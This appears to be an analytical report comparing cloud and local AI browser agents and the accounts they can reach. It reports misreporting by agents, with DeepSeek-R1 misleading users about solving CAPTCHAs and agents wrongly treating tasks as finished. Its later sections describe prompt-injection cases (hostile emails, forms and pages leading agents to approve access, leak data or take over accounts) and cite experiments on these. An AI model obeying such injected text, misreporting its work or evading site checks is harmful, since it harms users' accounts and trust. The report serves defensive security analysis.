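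With this permission, Google's agent can start new logged-in sessions as well as use existing ones. Microsoft's agent in Edge can use a live login but not a saved password, so an expired session stops it until the user steps in. Google's agent asks the user to review its plan before it begins, and Google designed it to seek confirmation before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Users have to complete payments themselves. They can also turn the feature off, but Google's help page doesn't describe an equivalent of Atlas's logged-out mode.

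Google then combined the two kinds of browser in one product. It launched Gemini Spark, a personal agent, in May 2026. Spark at first had only a remote browser, as Li confirms in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*. On 30 July, Google let Spark use desktop Chrome, with the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords, starting in the United States. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026), in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*, suggested using it to arrange apartment viewings or begin a flight booking. This let Spark get further through a task before the user had to take over, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*.

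The two browsers do not share sessions. If the user closes the laptop halfway through a task, Spark may continue in the remote browser, where it has to stop at the first sign-in page. The same request can therefore give the agent access to different accounts, depending on whether the user's computer is awake. Stopping the agent in Chrome doesn't necessarily end the task, because Spark may try to finish it another way, such as in the remote browser. To be sure the task ends, the user has to cancel it in Spark.

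### The routes side by side

| Product and date | Machine | Logins the agent could use | Default | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner, December 2024 | User's | Probably those open in Chrome | Active tab only | Trusted testers |
| Project Mariner, May 2025 | Google's | Those the user opened by taking over | Pause for passwords and payment details | US subscribers on AI Ultra |
| Copilot Actions, June 2025 | Microsoft's | Those the user opened by taking over | No access to data saved in the local browser | US subscribers on Copilot Pro |
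| Comet, July 2025 | User's | Those open in Comet | Agent carries on once started | Subscribers on Perplexity's most expensive plan |
| Opera Neon, July 2025 | User's | Those open in Neon | Existing session, high-risk pages blocked | People invited from a waiting list |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | User's | Those open in the Chrome profile | Confirmation for high-risk actions, some categories blocked | 1,000 Max subscribers |
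| Copilot Actions in Edge, October 2025 | User's | Those open in the Edge profile | Cookies shared, saved passwords withheld | Limited US preview |
| Chrome auto browse, January 2026 | User's | Those open in Chrome, plus saved passwords with permission | Existing sessions available | US subscribers on AI Pro and Ultra |
| Copilot Cowork browsing, by August 2026 | User's | Those open in the Edge profile | Off until an administrator enables it | Organisations that turned it on |
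| Gemini Spark with Chrome, July 2026 | User's, or Google's if the device is unavailable | Those open in Chrome, plus saved passwords with permission | Confirmation for each browsing task | Spark users in the US |

Microsoft's business tool is the clearest case of a vendor replacing a remote browser with a local one. For consumers, Microsoft added a local agent in Edge but kept the cloud version. Anthropic also moved towards using people's logged-in browsers, but its earlier tool was one that developers ran themselves, so it had no hosted consumer browser to replace. Google's Mariner went from local to remote, which makes OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to close Atlas and bring back a cloud browser look less unusual, though OpenAI kept a Chrome extension throughout.

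The largest companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have each offered both a remote browser and an agent that uses the user's existing sessions. They divide the work in a similar way. The remote browser can keep working while the user is away, and the local agent can access accounts without a new sign-in. Neither does both jobs well. For example, Cowork can't browse overnight, and Spark's remote browser has to wait at a login page until the user returns.

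### Small first releases and what they limited

Vendors released nearly every local agent in the table to a restricted group first. Staged release can only partly substitute for isolation, though vendors may have used it that way. The expected damage from attacks depends on how many people use an agent, how often an attack fools it, and what a fooled agent can reach. A small release reduces the number of people exposed, but a fooled agent can still reach the mailbox a user has open in another tab.

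Each of Anthropic's 1,000 testers was probably more exposed than a later customer with the same accounts, because the safeguards were weaker. In the company's tests at the time, 11.2% of attacks still succeeded with the new defences on. The ban on financial sites and the advice to avoid legal and medical ones protected individual testers. Both measures are a kind of isolation by category of website.

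Anthropic did link the number of users to security more openly than its competitors. It promised to widen access as its safety measures improved. The dates in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show how quickly it did so, and what else changed at each step:

- On 16 September 2025, three weeks into the pilot, access grew to 10,000 Max subscribers. Claude could now continue a long task after the user switched to another tab.
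- On 29 September, Anthropic admitted the remaining Max subscribers on the waiting list and let Claude work across several tabs at once.
- On 24 November, all Max subscribers got the extension. They could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further questions.
- On 18 December, Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan and gave administrators controls over which sites Claude could use.

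Anthropic gave the agent more freedom as it admitted more users. If Anthropic had wanted only to limit risk while defences matured, one might have expected it to hold the agent's powers steady as the group grew. There is some evidence that defences influenced the timing, since the November expansion coincided with the release of Opus 4.5, the model with which Anthropic first deployed probes that scan web content for likely attacks. But subscribers could also choose two other models that day, and Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the four steps to a security result in the release notes.

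General availability was also less of a milestone than it sounds. Anthropic had tied it to fixing vulnerabilities, but took less than four months to offer the extension to all its paying customers as a beta. Existing users saw a bigger change in August 2026, when Claude began to approve actions it judged safe, with a separate classifier checking them, unless the user switched this off.

A pilot is also less useful for learning about attacks than about ordinary use. Anthropic was right that internal tests can't reproduce the way people browse, but criminals have little reason to write traps for an agent with 1,000 users. A pilot with few attacks is therefore weak evidence that the product will withstand them once millions of people have it.

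Vendors released their remote products in stages just as carefully, which is the best reason to doubt that they limited early releases mainly to compensate for missing isolation. Operator started with OpenAI's Pro subscribers, Mariner's cloud version with subscribers to Google's top plan, and Copilot Tasks with a small group of testers. Cost may explain some of this, since Android Authority notes that agents like Mariner need a lot of computing power. Some agents with access to everyday logins became widely available faster. Microsoft's preview in Edge was free while its cloud version required a subscription, and Comet went from Perplexity's most expensive plan to a free download in about three months.

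## What vendors gained by using existing logins

Vendors gave four practical reasons for running agents in browsers where people had already signed in. The agent can use the many work tools that have no connector, it can see the pages users have open, users don't have to log in again, and websites are less likely to block the agent. Analysts added a commercial reason: a browser gives its maker an audience and data about what that audience does.

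Most of these benefits are also available without existing logins. A cloud browser can use a site that has no connector once the user signs in there, and a separate browser on the user's computer reaches websites from the same internet address as the everyday one. Existing logins mainly spare the user the extra sign-in. No published study has compared the same agent on the same tasks with and without existing logins, so the evidence for their value comes from usage figures, benchmark tests and a journalist's trial of a cloud browser.

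### Tools without a connector

Anthropic justified Claude in Chrome partly by pointing to tools that have no connector, such as internal dashboards. The argument is plausible because someone has to build each connector, and few developers have reason to build one for a portal that only one supplier's customers use.

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, made a similar argument about phones. In an interview quoted by the technology writer Siegler, he complained that an assistant on iOS or Android can't easily call other apps, so it can't compare Uber's prices with Lyft's. He described the browser as "a containerized operating system" in which an agent can open such services in hidden tabs if the user is already logged in.

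OpenAI also recommends the browser for tasks that dedicated integrations don't cover. It tells users of its cloud browser to prefer a connected app when one supports the task directly. Codex uses plugins where dedicated integrations exist, and Chrome where it needs a login.

The vendors' examples fit this argument less well, because connectors for email and calendars already existed. OpenAI lists Gmail among the sites for which Codex should use Chrome. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 pilot announcement that its staff had used early versions of the extension to manage calendars, schedule meetings and draft email replies. But the connectors that ChatGPT agent launched with could only read data, so in such cases the browser may have made up for a connector's limits rather than its absence.

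The supply of connectors has also grown. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. That total doesn't show whether any of the tools can open a particular company's expense system. According to the paper, there is also limited evidence about which environments agents access, so nobody can yet measure how often browsers make up for missing connectors.

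Even a large gap would show only that agents need to use signed-in websites, which they can do without the user's everyday browser. People can sign in to a utility account or accounting software through OpenAI's cloud browser, for example.

### The cost of signing in again

In a July 2025 podcast, transcribed in Metacast's *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app*, Srinivas argued for one interface that the user and the agent could both operate, "where logins are actually seamless". If the agent got stuck, the user could take over in the same window. He contrasted this with "creating virtual servers with all your logins", which would make users worry about privacy.

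The company behind Manus, the general-purpose agent, sells both local and cloud versions of its browser. According to a table in Manus documentation, the local version uses the logins in the user's browser, while the cloud version requires the user to log in within the session.

Some vendors marketed this difference in convenience as a difference in capability. Y Combinator's *BrowserOS*, the founders' launch post for an open-source agent browser, says that agents on remote computers, such as Operator, "can't log into your Gmail, LinkedIn, or company tools". But Operator's users could sign in to Gmail by taking over the remote browser. Manus similarly describes paid subscriptions and enterprise systems as inaccessible from the cloud, yet the guide to its own cloud browser suggests having the agent post to a company's Twitter and LinkedIn accounts.

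MacStories tested OpenAI's cloud browser the day after sign-in arrived in August 2026, and the results give some idea of the inconvenience. The reviewer could not get the feature to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. In other cases the cloud browser asked the reviewer to take over, but its window froze or the login panel never appeared.

Logging in worked better on an iPhone. On a site with a simple username and password, the reviewer filled in a form that appeared, and the agent then answered questions using the account. On Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHA challenges by hand, after which the agent retrieved and analysed the data as asked. Both logins carried over to the Mac, so the reviewer could use the sites there without signing in again.

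This is one person's experience with a few websites and a new product. The frozen windows were faults that OpenAI could fix, so they don't count against cloud browsers in general. The CAPTCHA and the refused logins are more likely to recur, because websites control them. The trial also suggests that most of the trouble comes at the start, when the user signs in. Someone who checks the same two dashboards every morning signs in once, then again only when a session expires, while someone who sends the agent to a different account each day has to sign in nearly every time.

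OpenAI added the cookie import to Atlas, evidently to spare users repeated sign-ins. But the import also helped people switch browsers, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains from existing logins.

### Open pages and past browsing

OpenAI's main argument for Atlas was that the browser could give ChatGPT context, because it is where "all of your work, tools, and context come together". It quoted a student who used to take screenshots of lecture slides to ask ChatGPT about them, but no longer needed to because ChatGPT could see the page. Atlas could also remember details from sites the user had visited, if the user switched this on. For example, OpenAI said, a user could ask ChatGPT to find all the job postings they had looked at the previous week and summarise trends in them.

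The browser a person uses every day has an advantage over a new cloud browser because it has a record of last week's job search. This advantage is separate from the ability to act in accounts. An assistant can explain a lecture slide by reading one page, without clicking anything or using a login on any other site. A vendor could offer that help in a sidebar and still keep its agent in a separate browser. Context is therefore a better reason for OpenAI to build Atlas than to let the agent use every session in it.

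### Websites that block cloud browsers

A cloud browser connects to websites from a data centre. Ordinary users rarely do, so many sites treat such traffic as suspicious. Manus warns in *Cloud Browser* that its remote browser may trigger CAPTCHAs and security checks, and that some services may flag it as automated. It recommends the user's own browser for sites where this keeps happening. Manus promoted its local version by promising "no unfamiliar login attempts" and no CAPTCHA interruptions. OpenAI likewise warns that sites may block its cloud browser.

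Manus's promise combines two advantages. The customer's computer provides a familiar internet address, and the open session means the site has no new login to check. A separate browser on the user's machine, such as the one in the ChatGPT desktop app, has the familiar address but not the existing sessions. If blocking depends mostly on the address, vendors could avoid much of it without using anyone's everyday logins. Manus doesn't publish figures that show how much each advantage helps.

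OpenAI also tried to make its remote browser acceptable to websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs each request cryptographically. The website, or the security company that filters its traffic, uses OpenAI's public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which provide hosting or security for many sites, already recognise the signature, but on most of these services the site's operator still has to set a rule to allow the browser.

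A signature proves who is calling, which helps sites that want agents to visit but also lets other sites block them more reliably. An agent in the user's own browser is harder to distinguish from its user. This benefits the vendor, and some websites have challenged it in court.

### What people did with Comet's agent

The largest public study of people using such an agent is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), written by five researchers at Perplexity and one at Harvard. It covers activity in Perplexity's Comet desktop browser from its launch on 9 July to 22 October 2025. The researchers measured adoption of the agent using data on millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To find out who used it, they classified the occupations of 100,000 randomly chosen Comet users. They also classified, by task and website, all the agent queries made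 by a separate random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

The average user in the earliest group of Comet users, mostly subscribers on the most expensive plan, made nine times as many agent queries as someone who joined after Comet became free for everyone. People in digital technology were 28% of the agent's users and made 30% of the queries. Academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship were also prominent. Personal use accounted for 55% of queries, professional use for 30% and education for 16%.

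The websites people chose are the most informative result about logins. The shares below come from the study, and the last column describes how the sites ordinarily work.

| Website | Share of agent queries | Use without signing in |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 12.0% | Only files shared by open link |
| Email services | 11.2% | None |
| LinkedIn | 9.4% | Very limited |
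| YouTube | 7.0% | Watching public videos |
| Amazon | 3.5% | Searching, but not ordering |
| Instagram | 2.6% | Very limited |
| Messaging services | 2.5% | None |

Email and messaging require an account, and together they make up nearly 14% of queries. Adding LinkedIn and Google's document tools raises the share to about 35%. An agent limited to public pages would have been much less useful to the people who made these queries.

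That still doesn't show how often the agent used a login in the browser. Yang and colleagues don't report whether users were signed in to the sites where the agent worked. They also count a query as agentic whether the agent controls the browser or acts through a connector on an outside application, such as email or a calendar, so some of the email queries may not have used the browser's cookies.

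The study's closest measure of sign-in is the share of queries that involved registering for or logging in to accounts, which was 2.3%. This share might be low because people were already logged in, had signed in themselves before calling the agent, or had asked it to work on public pages.

People asked the agent to search much more often than to book, buy or send. Of the queries about flights and other transport, 93% involved a search and 9.5% a booking. Bookings appeared in 5.5% of lodging queries. About 20% of queries about buying goods involved adding something to a cart, and purchases fell below the 5% cut-off for the study's table. In email, 49% of queries involved searching and just under 10% sending. The usual request was closer to looking something up than to the grocery orders featured in launch announcements. The agent can often look up products and travel options without a login,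 but it needs one to search a mailbox.

The study can't test Anthropic's argument about company dashboards, because the researchers excluded enterprise customers, but its figures are consistent with the argument. The 16 most-used sites and groups of sites account for 64% of queries. More than a third of queries therefore took place on sites that each had a share of 1% or less, and developers are less likely to have built connectors for those sites.

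The researchers also left out people who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training, who may also be the people least willing to let an agent into their accounts. They excluded queries from Comet's incognito mode too. Private windows normally open without the user's existing cookies, so those queries might have provided a rough comparison with an agent that lacks the user's logins.

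The agent could also work in only one web environment at a time during the study. Perplexity began releasing a version that handled several tabs the day after the study period ended. The results therefore give little indication of how much people benefit when an agent can use everything they have open.

### Tests of reading, logging in and submitting

In 2025 Skyvern, which makes a browser agent, and its partner Halluminate published Web Bench, which measures how often agents succeed at 5,750 tasks on 452 popular websites. It divides them into "read" tasks, which involve finding information, and "write" tasks, which include logging in, filling out forms, entering security codes and downloading files. People checked each result.

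Collab365's *New benchmark shows web agents still fail* reports that agents scored above 70% on read tasks but only 46.6% on write tasks, and that the best fully automated agent completed 66% of tasks overall. The models tested are now old (one of the leaders was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so current agents would probably score higher. But a better model doesn't change a website's policy on automated visitors, so failures caused by blocking may have fallen less than other failures.

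Not being logged in explains only part of the gap between reading and writing, because write tasks are also longer and need more complicated clicks. A talk on the benchmark, summarised by AI Engineer, gave the example of an agent trying to submit a recipe to Allrecipes. The agent ran into two login steps and then a form that kept adding fields, and it never submitted the recipe. With an existing session, it could have skipped the login steps but would still have had to complete the form.

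Skyvern divided the failures into agent failures, such as missing a button or wrongly believing the task was finished, and infrastructure failures. The three largest infrastructure problems were websites blocking the browser, CAPTCHAs, and failed logins, for instance when Google's sign-in detected a bot. Skyvern doesn't give the share of failures each one caused in its text. It attributes most failures on read tasks to poor navigation and extracting the wrong information, whereas TubeGraph, in a machine-written summary of the talk, attributes them mainly to infrastructure. Web Bench is therefore good evidence that blocking and login problems caused failures in 2025, but it doesn't support an estimate of what share they caused.

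The categories also overlap. Skyvern describes agents that pressed "Submit" and treated the job as done even though a CAPTCHA had appeared. The website caused the obstacle, and the model failed to detect it. *BrowserArena* (2025), which tested agents on live websites, also found CAPTCHAs to be one of three consistent sources of failure. OpenAI's o4-mini tried a wider variety of ways around them than other models, while DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had solved them.

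One part of Web Bench comes close to the missing comparison. Skyvern ran its agent on its own cloud browsers and on those of another provider, Browserbase, and reported that its own browsers reached more websites and met fewer anti-bot measures. Skyvern sells that infrastructure, so it had an interest in the result, but the test suggests that the browser's setup affects success even when the agent stays the same. Neither cloud setup used a customer's existing sessions.

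A useful experiment would give one agent the same tasks in at least three browsers: the user's everyday profile, a separate profile on the same computer, and a cloud browser. Users would sign in to the second and third by hand. Comparing the two local profiles would show the value of existing sessions, and comparing the separate profile with the cloud browser would show the value of using the user's own machine. Companies with large products already have much of the data they would need. According to gmagazine, Perplexity and Harvard researchers found 10,000 pairs of nearly identical requests made to both a search tool and an agent. That project compared agents with search, but the same matching could compare a local agent with a remote one.

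### What the cloud browser does better

The main advantage of a cloud browser is not needing the user's computer. People can give OpenAI's version a task from a phone and then switch the phone off. Even while promoting its local browser, Manus called the cloud "the ideal environment" for most tasks, citing isolation, consistency and the ability to work on any device without installation.

A provider can also run many cloud browsers at once. David Mlcoch, whose company Asteroid sells them to businesses, said in Sacra's *Asteroid managed cloud browser workers*, "You can't run 1,000 instances of Comet on your laptop." He has a commercial interest in the point, but it is hard to dispute. An insurance office that wants hundreds of quotes gains little from an agent that runs in one employee's browser. Running tasks in parallel matters less for one person with a few errands.

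Whether existing logins matter more than the ability to run unattended in a remote browser depends on whether the user is present. The most common task in the Comet study was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of queries. Students doing those exercises were probably at their computers with the course site already open, and had little use for an agent that keeps working overnight. Someone who wants invoices reconciled by morning might accept signing in once to a remote browser if the session lasts.

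### Distribution, data and the question of motive

Outside observers focused more on how a browser could benefit the vendor. Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025) described Atlas as an attempt to become the place where people start on the internet. *Don’t Call It A Browser War*, from the research firm Forrester, argued that a browser would let OpenAI follow what people do outside ChatGPT. It added that OpenAI could bring shopping by agents close to reality if the browser also handled users' logins.

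OpenAI's data policy was narrower than Forrester's description might suggest. By default, OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people browsed in Atlas. However, if users had already allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, that permission extended to their chats in Atlas, including web content they attached and the browser memories that informed those chats. Apart from training, a company can also use what people do in its browser to learn which features to build.

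A company can pursue either distribution or access to users' logins without the other. Anthropic's extension uses existing logins in Google's browser. OpenAI kept its Chrome extension after closing Atlas, which suggests it valued the access itself, though the extension also makes ChatGPT available to a very large number of people who would never have installed Atlas.

Vendors' published reasons aren't enough to establish which of these considerations motivated them. Vendors write launch posts to persuade customers, so they have reason to mention the convenience of not logging in again and to leave out any interest in what users do on other websites. Their stated reasons also change with the occasion. In a 2025 statement quoted by eWeek, Anthropic said it saw browser-using AI as "inevitable" and described its safety work as urgent because such agents were already appearing. A year later it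 emphasised tools without connectors. Both reasons may have been sincere, but neither document shows how much each one mattered in the decision, or whether Anthropic considered a separate browser and rejected it.

Claims about safety need the same caution. Srinivas said in the podcast that "everything can stay secure" with a browser on the user's own device, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent.

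OpenAI gave users only a partial explanation for closing Atlas. It said that it was building on what it had learned from the browser, but gave no figures for how many people used it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was cutting side projects to chase Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) noted that Fidji Simo had told employees in March to avoid "side quests", but doubted that OpenAI saw Atlas as one, because its functions survived in the desktop app and the Chrome extension. The two outlets disagreed about why Atlas closed, although both had access to the same public statements.

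## Which harms a separate browser prevents

An agent that can use existing logins saves its user some work, but an attacker who takes it over can also do more harm. How much more depends on where the browser runs and which accounts it can open. Working this out doesn't require knowing how often attacks succeed, so this section assumes that a prompt injection has worked and the agent is following an attacker's instructions.

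### What an attacker can reach

Four kinds of things may then be within reach:

1. The user's device and files, including other apps and any pages on a home or office network that outsiders can't open.
2. Existing sessions, meaning the accounts the user signed in to for ordinary browsing.
3. Sessions opened for the task, meaning the accounts the user signed in to so that the agent could work there.
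4. Data the agent has already read, which stays in its record of the task after it leaves the page.

An attacker who controls the agent doesn't automatically control the device. Browsers keep web pages from accessing the computer's files, and the agent has only the tools its vendor gave it. For example, OpenAI gave Atlas's agent no way to download files.

An attacker might gain more access through a flaw in the browser itself. According to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, many agent browsers are weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source software they run on. An attacker could use prompt injection to steer the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw. In a cloud browser, the same exploit would affect the vendor's machine instead of the user's laptop, although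 it might expose the cookies stored on that machine.

Trail of Bits points out that a separate browser stops the agent from reusing the cookies or reading the history in the user's everyday browser, and from adding to either. In one of the company's demonstrations, a malicious page led an agent to sign the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have typed private information into it, thinking it was their own. In another, the attacker filled the user's browsing history with pages the user had never chosen to visit.

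The five arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Device and files | Existing sessions | Sessions opened for the task | Data already read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud browser without logins | No | No | There are none | Yes |
| Cloud browser with logins | No | No | Yes, plus any left from earlier tasks | Yes |
| Separate profile on the user's computer | Only through the agent's tools or a browser flaw | No, unless the user copied them in | Yes, plus any left from earlier tasks | Yes |
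| User's own browser, logins withheld | Only through the agent's tools or a browser flaw | Only those the user approves | Yes | Yes |
| User's own browser, existing logins | Only through the agent's tools or a browser flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row. Once the agent has read something, no choice of browser takes it back.

### Paying one bill in five browsers

Suppose a user asks the agent to find an electricity bill in an email account and pay it on the utility's website. One message in the inbox comes from an attacker, and the agent obeys the instructions hidden in it.

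In a cloud browser without logins, the agent can't get past the email provider's sign-in page, so it never sees the hostile message and doesn't pay the bill. If the assistant fetches the email through a connector instead, the hostile text can arrive with the bill. The agent still can't enter the utility account, but it could type the fetched messages into a form on a public website.

Once the user signs in to the mailbox and the utility account in a cloud browser, the attacker can use both. The agent might forward tax documents from the mailbox or change the contact details at the utility. It can't use the bank account open in another tab on the user's laptop, because the remote browser has no cookie for the bank, and it can't read the laptop's files. A cloud browser therefore protects the device and the user's other accounts, but not the accounts the user has signed in to there.

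That protection has two gaps. The first is sessions left over from earlier tasks. If the user signed in to accounting software last week and the session is still active, the hostile message can send the agent there too. The Operator leak that Meng and colleagues analysed worked this way, through an account unrelated to the task.

The second gap is the mailbox itself. Signing an agent in to email alone can expose many other accounts, because websites often send password-reset links and sign-in codes by email. The agent could request a reset at an online shop, read the message and choose a new password. The attacker would then have an account that the user never opened in the cloud browser, unless the shop also required a second factor that doesn't pass through email.

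A separate profile on the user's computer exposes the same two accounts and has the same gaps. But the browser runs on the machine that holds the user's files, so a malicious download or a browser flaw matters more.

If the agent runs in the user's own browser but without the user's logins, it can't pay the bill until the user gives it access to both accounts. If the user approves only those two, the agent can't reach the other accounts, much as in a separate profile.

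An agent in the user's own browser can start immediately because the user is already logged in. A hostile message can also send it to the user's bank, employer or any other site with a live session. The attacker doesn't need to know which accounts are open, because the agent can try the common ones and see which pages load without a password.

For this errand, then, the mailbox and the utility account are about equally exposed in every arrangement that gets the bill paid. The choice of browser changes the danger to everything else. Requiring confirmation before a payment, as OpenAI's cloud browser does, could stop the agent from sending money in any of these browsers, but it would help less against an agent that only reads and copies information.

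### The confused deputy

The email provider and the utility have little chance of catching the attack, because every request comes from a browser where the user had signed in. The agent has become a confused deputy, which is a program that holds authority from one party and lets another party choose what to use it on, without checking that the authority was given for that use.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates the problem with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the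 records. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using. He did not blame the code or the operating system's check.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, finds the same structure in browser agents, where the agent has the authority of the signed-in session and presses the button named on the page. In the main scenario, a support engineer asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page presents an outside program's request for access as an unfinished step, and the agent approves the request. In the other scenario, the agent registers a web address that will receive the account's billing data. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs without a defence, and in none of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the hostile one.

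The test favoured the attacker because Hossen ran it on his own server, which treated the agent as signed in and granted access without asking for a password or a second confirmation. In one variation, the user's task named one account and the page asked for access to another. Of the two models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs and GPT-5.5 in none. A model can sometimes notice a mismatch, but only if the task gives it something to compare the page with, and the engineer's request for a summary named no account.

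Older web defences don't help much here. In a forged request, a malicious page makes the user's browser submit something to another site. Websites usually defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. The agent opens that form and fills it in, so its request passes the check.

Adding more agents can make the problem worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user lets an agent summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The second agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

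### Why the same-origin policy doesn't contain an agent

The same-origin policy might seem to be the natural barrier between a mailbox and a utility account, since it exists to keep websites apart. It fails because of what it checks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set out the rule in terms of a source page, where data comes from, and a sink page, where data may end up. When a script on the sink page tries to read data from the source page, the browser allows it only if

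origin(sink) = origin(source)

An agent paying the bill never triggers this check, because it reads the amount in the mailbox and types it into the utility's site, as a user would.

Wang and colleagues therefore apply the comparison to the text that the agent is about to write. That text carries the origins of all the data the agent used to produce it, including data the agent summarised or recalculated. If any of those origins differs from the sink's, the write may be a violation, depending on what the user asked for. Copying the account number from the bill to the utility's payment form crosses origins, but the user asked for it. Copying the number to a stranger's web form would be a violation, though the agent's clicks and keystrokes might look much the same.

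The SOPBench benchmark pairs ten kinds of source page, such as a bank, a pharmacy or a mailbox, with five kinds of sink page (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for 50 pairs in total. In each run, the agent first does a task involving private data on the source page, then a harmless task on the sink page. The benchmark measures two kinds of violation. In a passive violation, the agent carelessly moves data across origins without any attacker involved. In a proactive violation, an attacker has placed instructions on the sink page. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the information the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't count.

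Wang and colleagues ran each open-source browser 100 times per pair. Comet and Atlas needed a person to operate them and got only three runs per pair. Across all pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. Three runs are too few to judge any single pair, but the totals show that leaks were common.

Leak rates varied greatly with the kind of sink page. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms and 12 of 30 on GitHub. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked it in 81% to 100% of runs on Google Forms, depending on the source, and in 3% to 42% on Reddit. One likely reason is that forms exist to collect information, so a request for one more detail looks normal. Attacks succeeded more often when attackers refined their text automatically. In one pairing, the success rate against SeeAct, an older agent, rose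 from 42% to 84%.

These rates probably overstate the danger of a chance encounter with an attack. The researchers wrote each attack to ask for the information the agent had just handled, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had been doing. The pages were also mostly synthetic, which kept real people's data out of the test but may have made them easier for the agent to handle.

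The passive result, in which BrowserOS violated the policy in 100% of runs, needs more caution. The researchers had embedded the source page inside the sink page and asked the agent to summarise everything and put the summary in a text box, so an agent that followed the instructions would violate the policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note that embedded pages on today's web generally don't contain secrets, because sites restrict who may embed them and browsers restrict their cookies. Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no attack present.

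The proactive attack does not depend on whose computer runs the browser. The private data came from the agent's record of earlier steps, which an agent using a cloud browser also keeps. Moving the browser to the vendor's machine would not have prevented these leaks, but starting the second job with an empty record would have.

The policy also doesn't cover attacks that move no data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe one site using the agent to submit a form on another, for instance to change a setting. A site may also learn about the user even if the agent never types a secret into it. *AgentTell* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to look up their staff-directory record and then find relevant resources on a second website. The user tells the agent not to reveal their other accounts or personal details to any site. The agent's choices on the second site can still hint at the user's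 job title or department. This doesn't break the browser's separation of origins, because the second site only observes what the agent does there.

### One account and forty

A simple formula shows how the number of open accounts and the agent's resistance to attack combine:

expected loss = hostile encounters × success rate × harm within reach

The figures below are invented and based on the assumptions that an agent meets 20 hostile messages or pages a year, 1% of them succeed, and each open account puts $1,000 at risk.

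| | One open account | Forty open accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile encounters per year | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harm within reach | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $200 | $8,000 |

The vendor would have to cut the attack success rate from 1% to 0.025%, or one attack in 4,000, to reduce the loss with forty accounts to $200 through better defences alone. Closing 39 of the accounts to the agent would have the same effect without any improvement in the model.

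The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a successful attack ruins all forty accounts. If the attack reaches only five before the user notices, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. Accounts also differ in value, and a savings account may matter more than the other 39 together. The number of encounters may not stay fixed either, since an agent that reads more inboxes and message boards will probably encounter more hostile text. The expected loss is also an average. With these numbers, most users would lose nothing in a given year and a few would lose a great deal.

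The formula also shows that how much a vulnerability rate matters depends on what a successful attack can reach. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% rate is unacceptable when an agent has full access to banking, email and company systems. That is persuasive for an agent with all those accounts open, but much less so for one signed in only to a library account, where a successful attack might leave the user with a few unwanted reservations.

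A cloud browser starts near the left-hand column but can move away from it as the user signs in to more sites. Someone who signs in to a new site every week or two and never clears the sessions may have twenty or thirty accounts open in it after a year, not counting expired sessions.

### Sessions on the vendor's machines

Those leftover sessions are also a drawback of the cloud arrangement, because their cookies are stored on the vendor's machines. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft of such credentials among the main threats to systems of agents, in which an attacker copies a credential from an agent or one of its tools and uses it elsewhere.

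A break-in at a vendor could expose many customers' accounts at once, while malicious software that steals cookies from a laptop exposes only one person's. This makes the vendor a more attractive target, but a large AI company probably guards its servers better than most people guard their laptops. Which risk is greater depends on security measures that OpenAI's help page doesn't describe.

The session also now sits "somewhere you cannot see," as Notebookcheck put it, while the laptop is shut in a bag. Signing out on the laptop doesn't normally end the cloud browser's session, because the two browsers have separate sessions. The user has to remember to clear that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. Deleting the cookie signs the cloud browser out, but a stolen copy could go on working until the website ends the session. Some sites let customers sign out everywhere at once, which is safer if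 something seems wrong.

Clearing a browser also doesn't undo what the agent did in it. The access that Hossen's agents approved would continue after the browser closed, until somebody noticed the new permission and revoked it. A rule that forwards incoming email would also keep working until somebody noticed and removed it.

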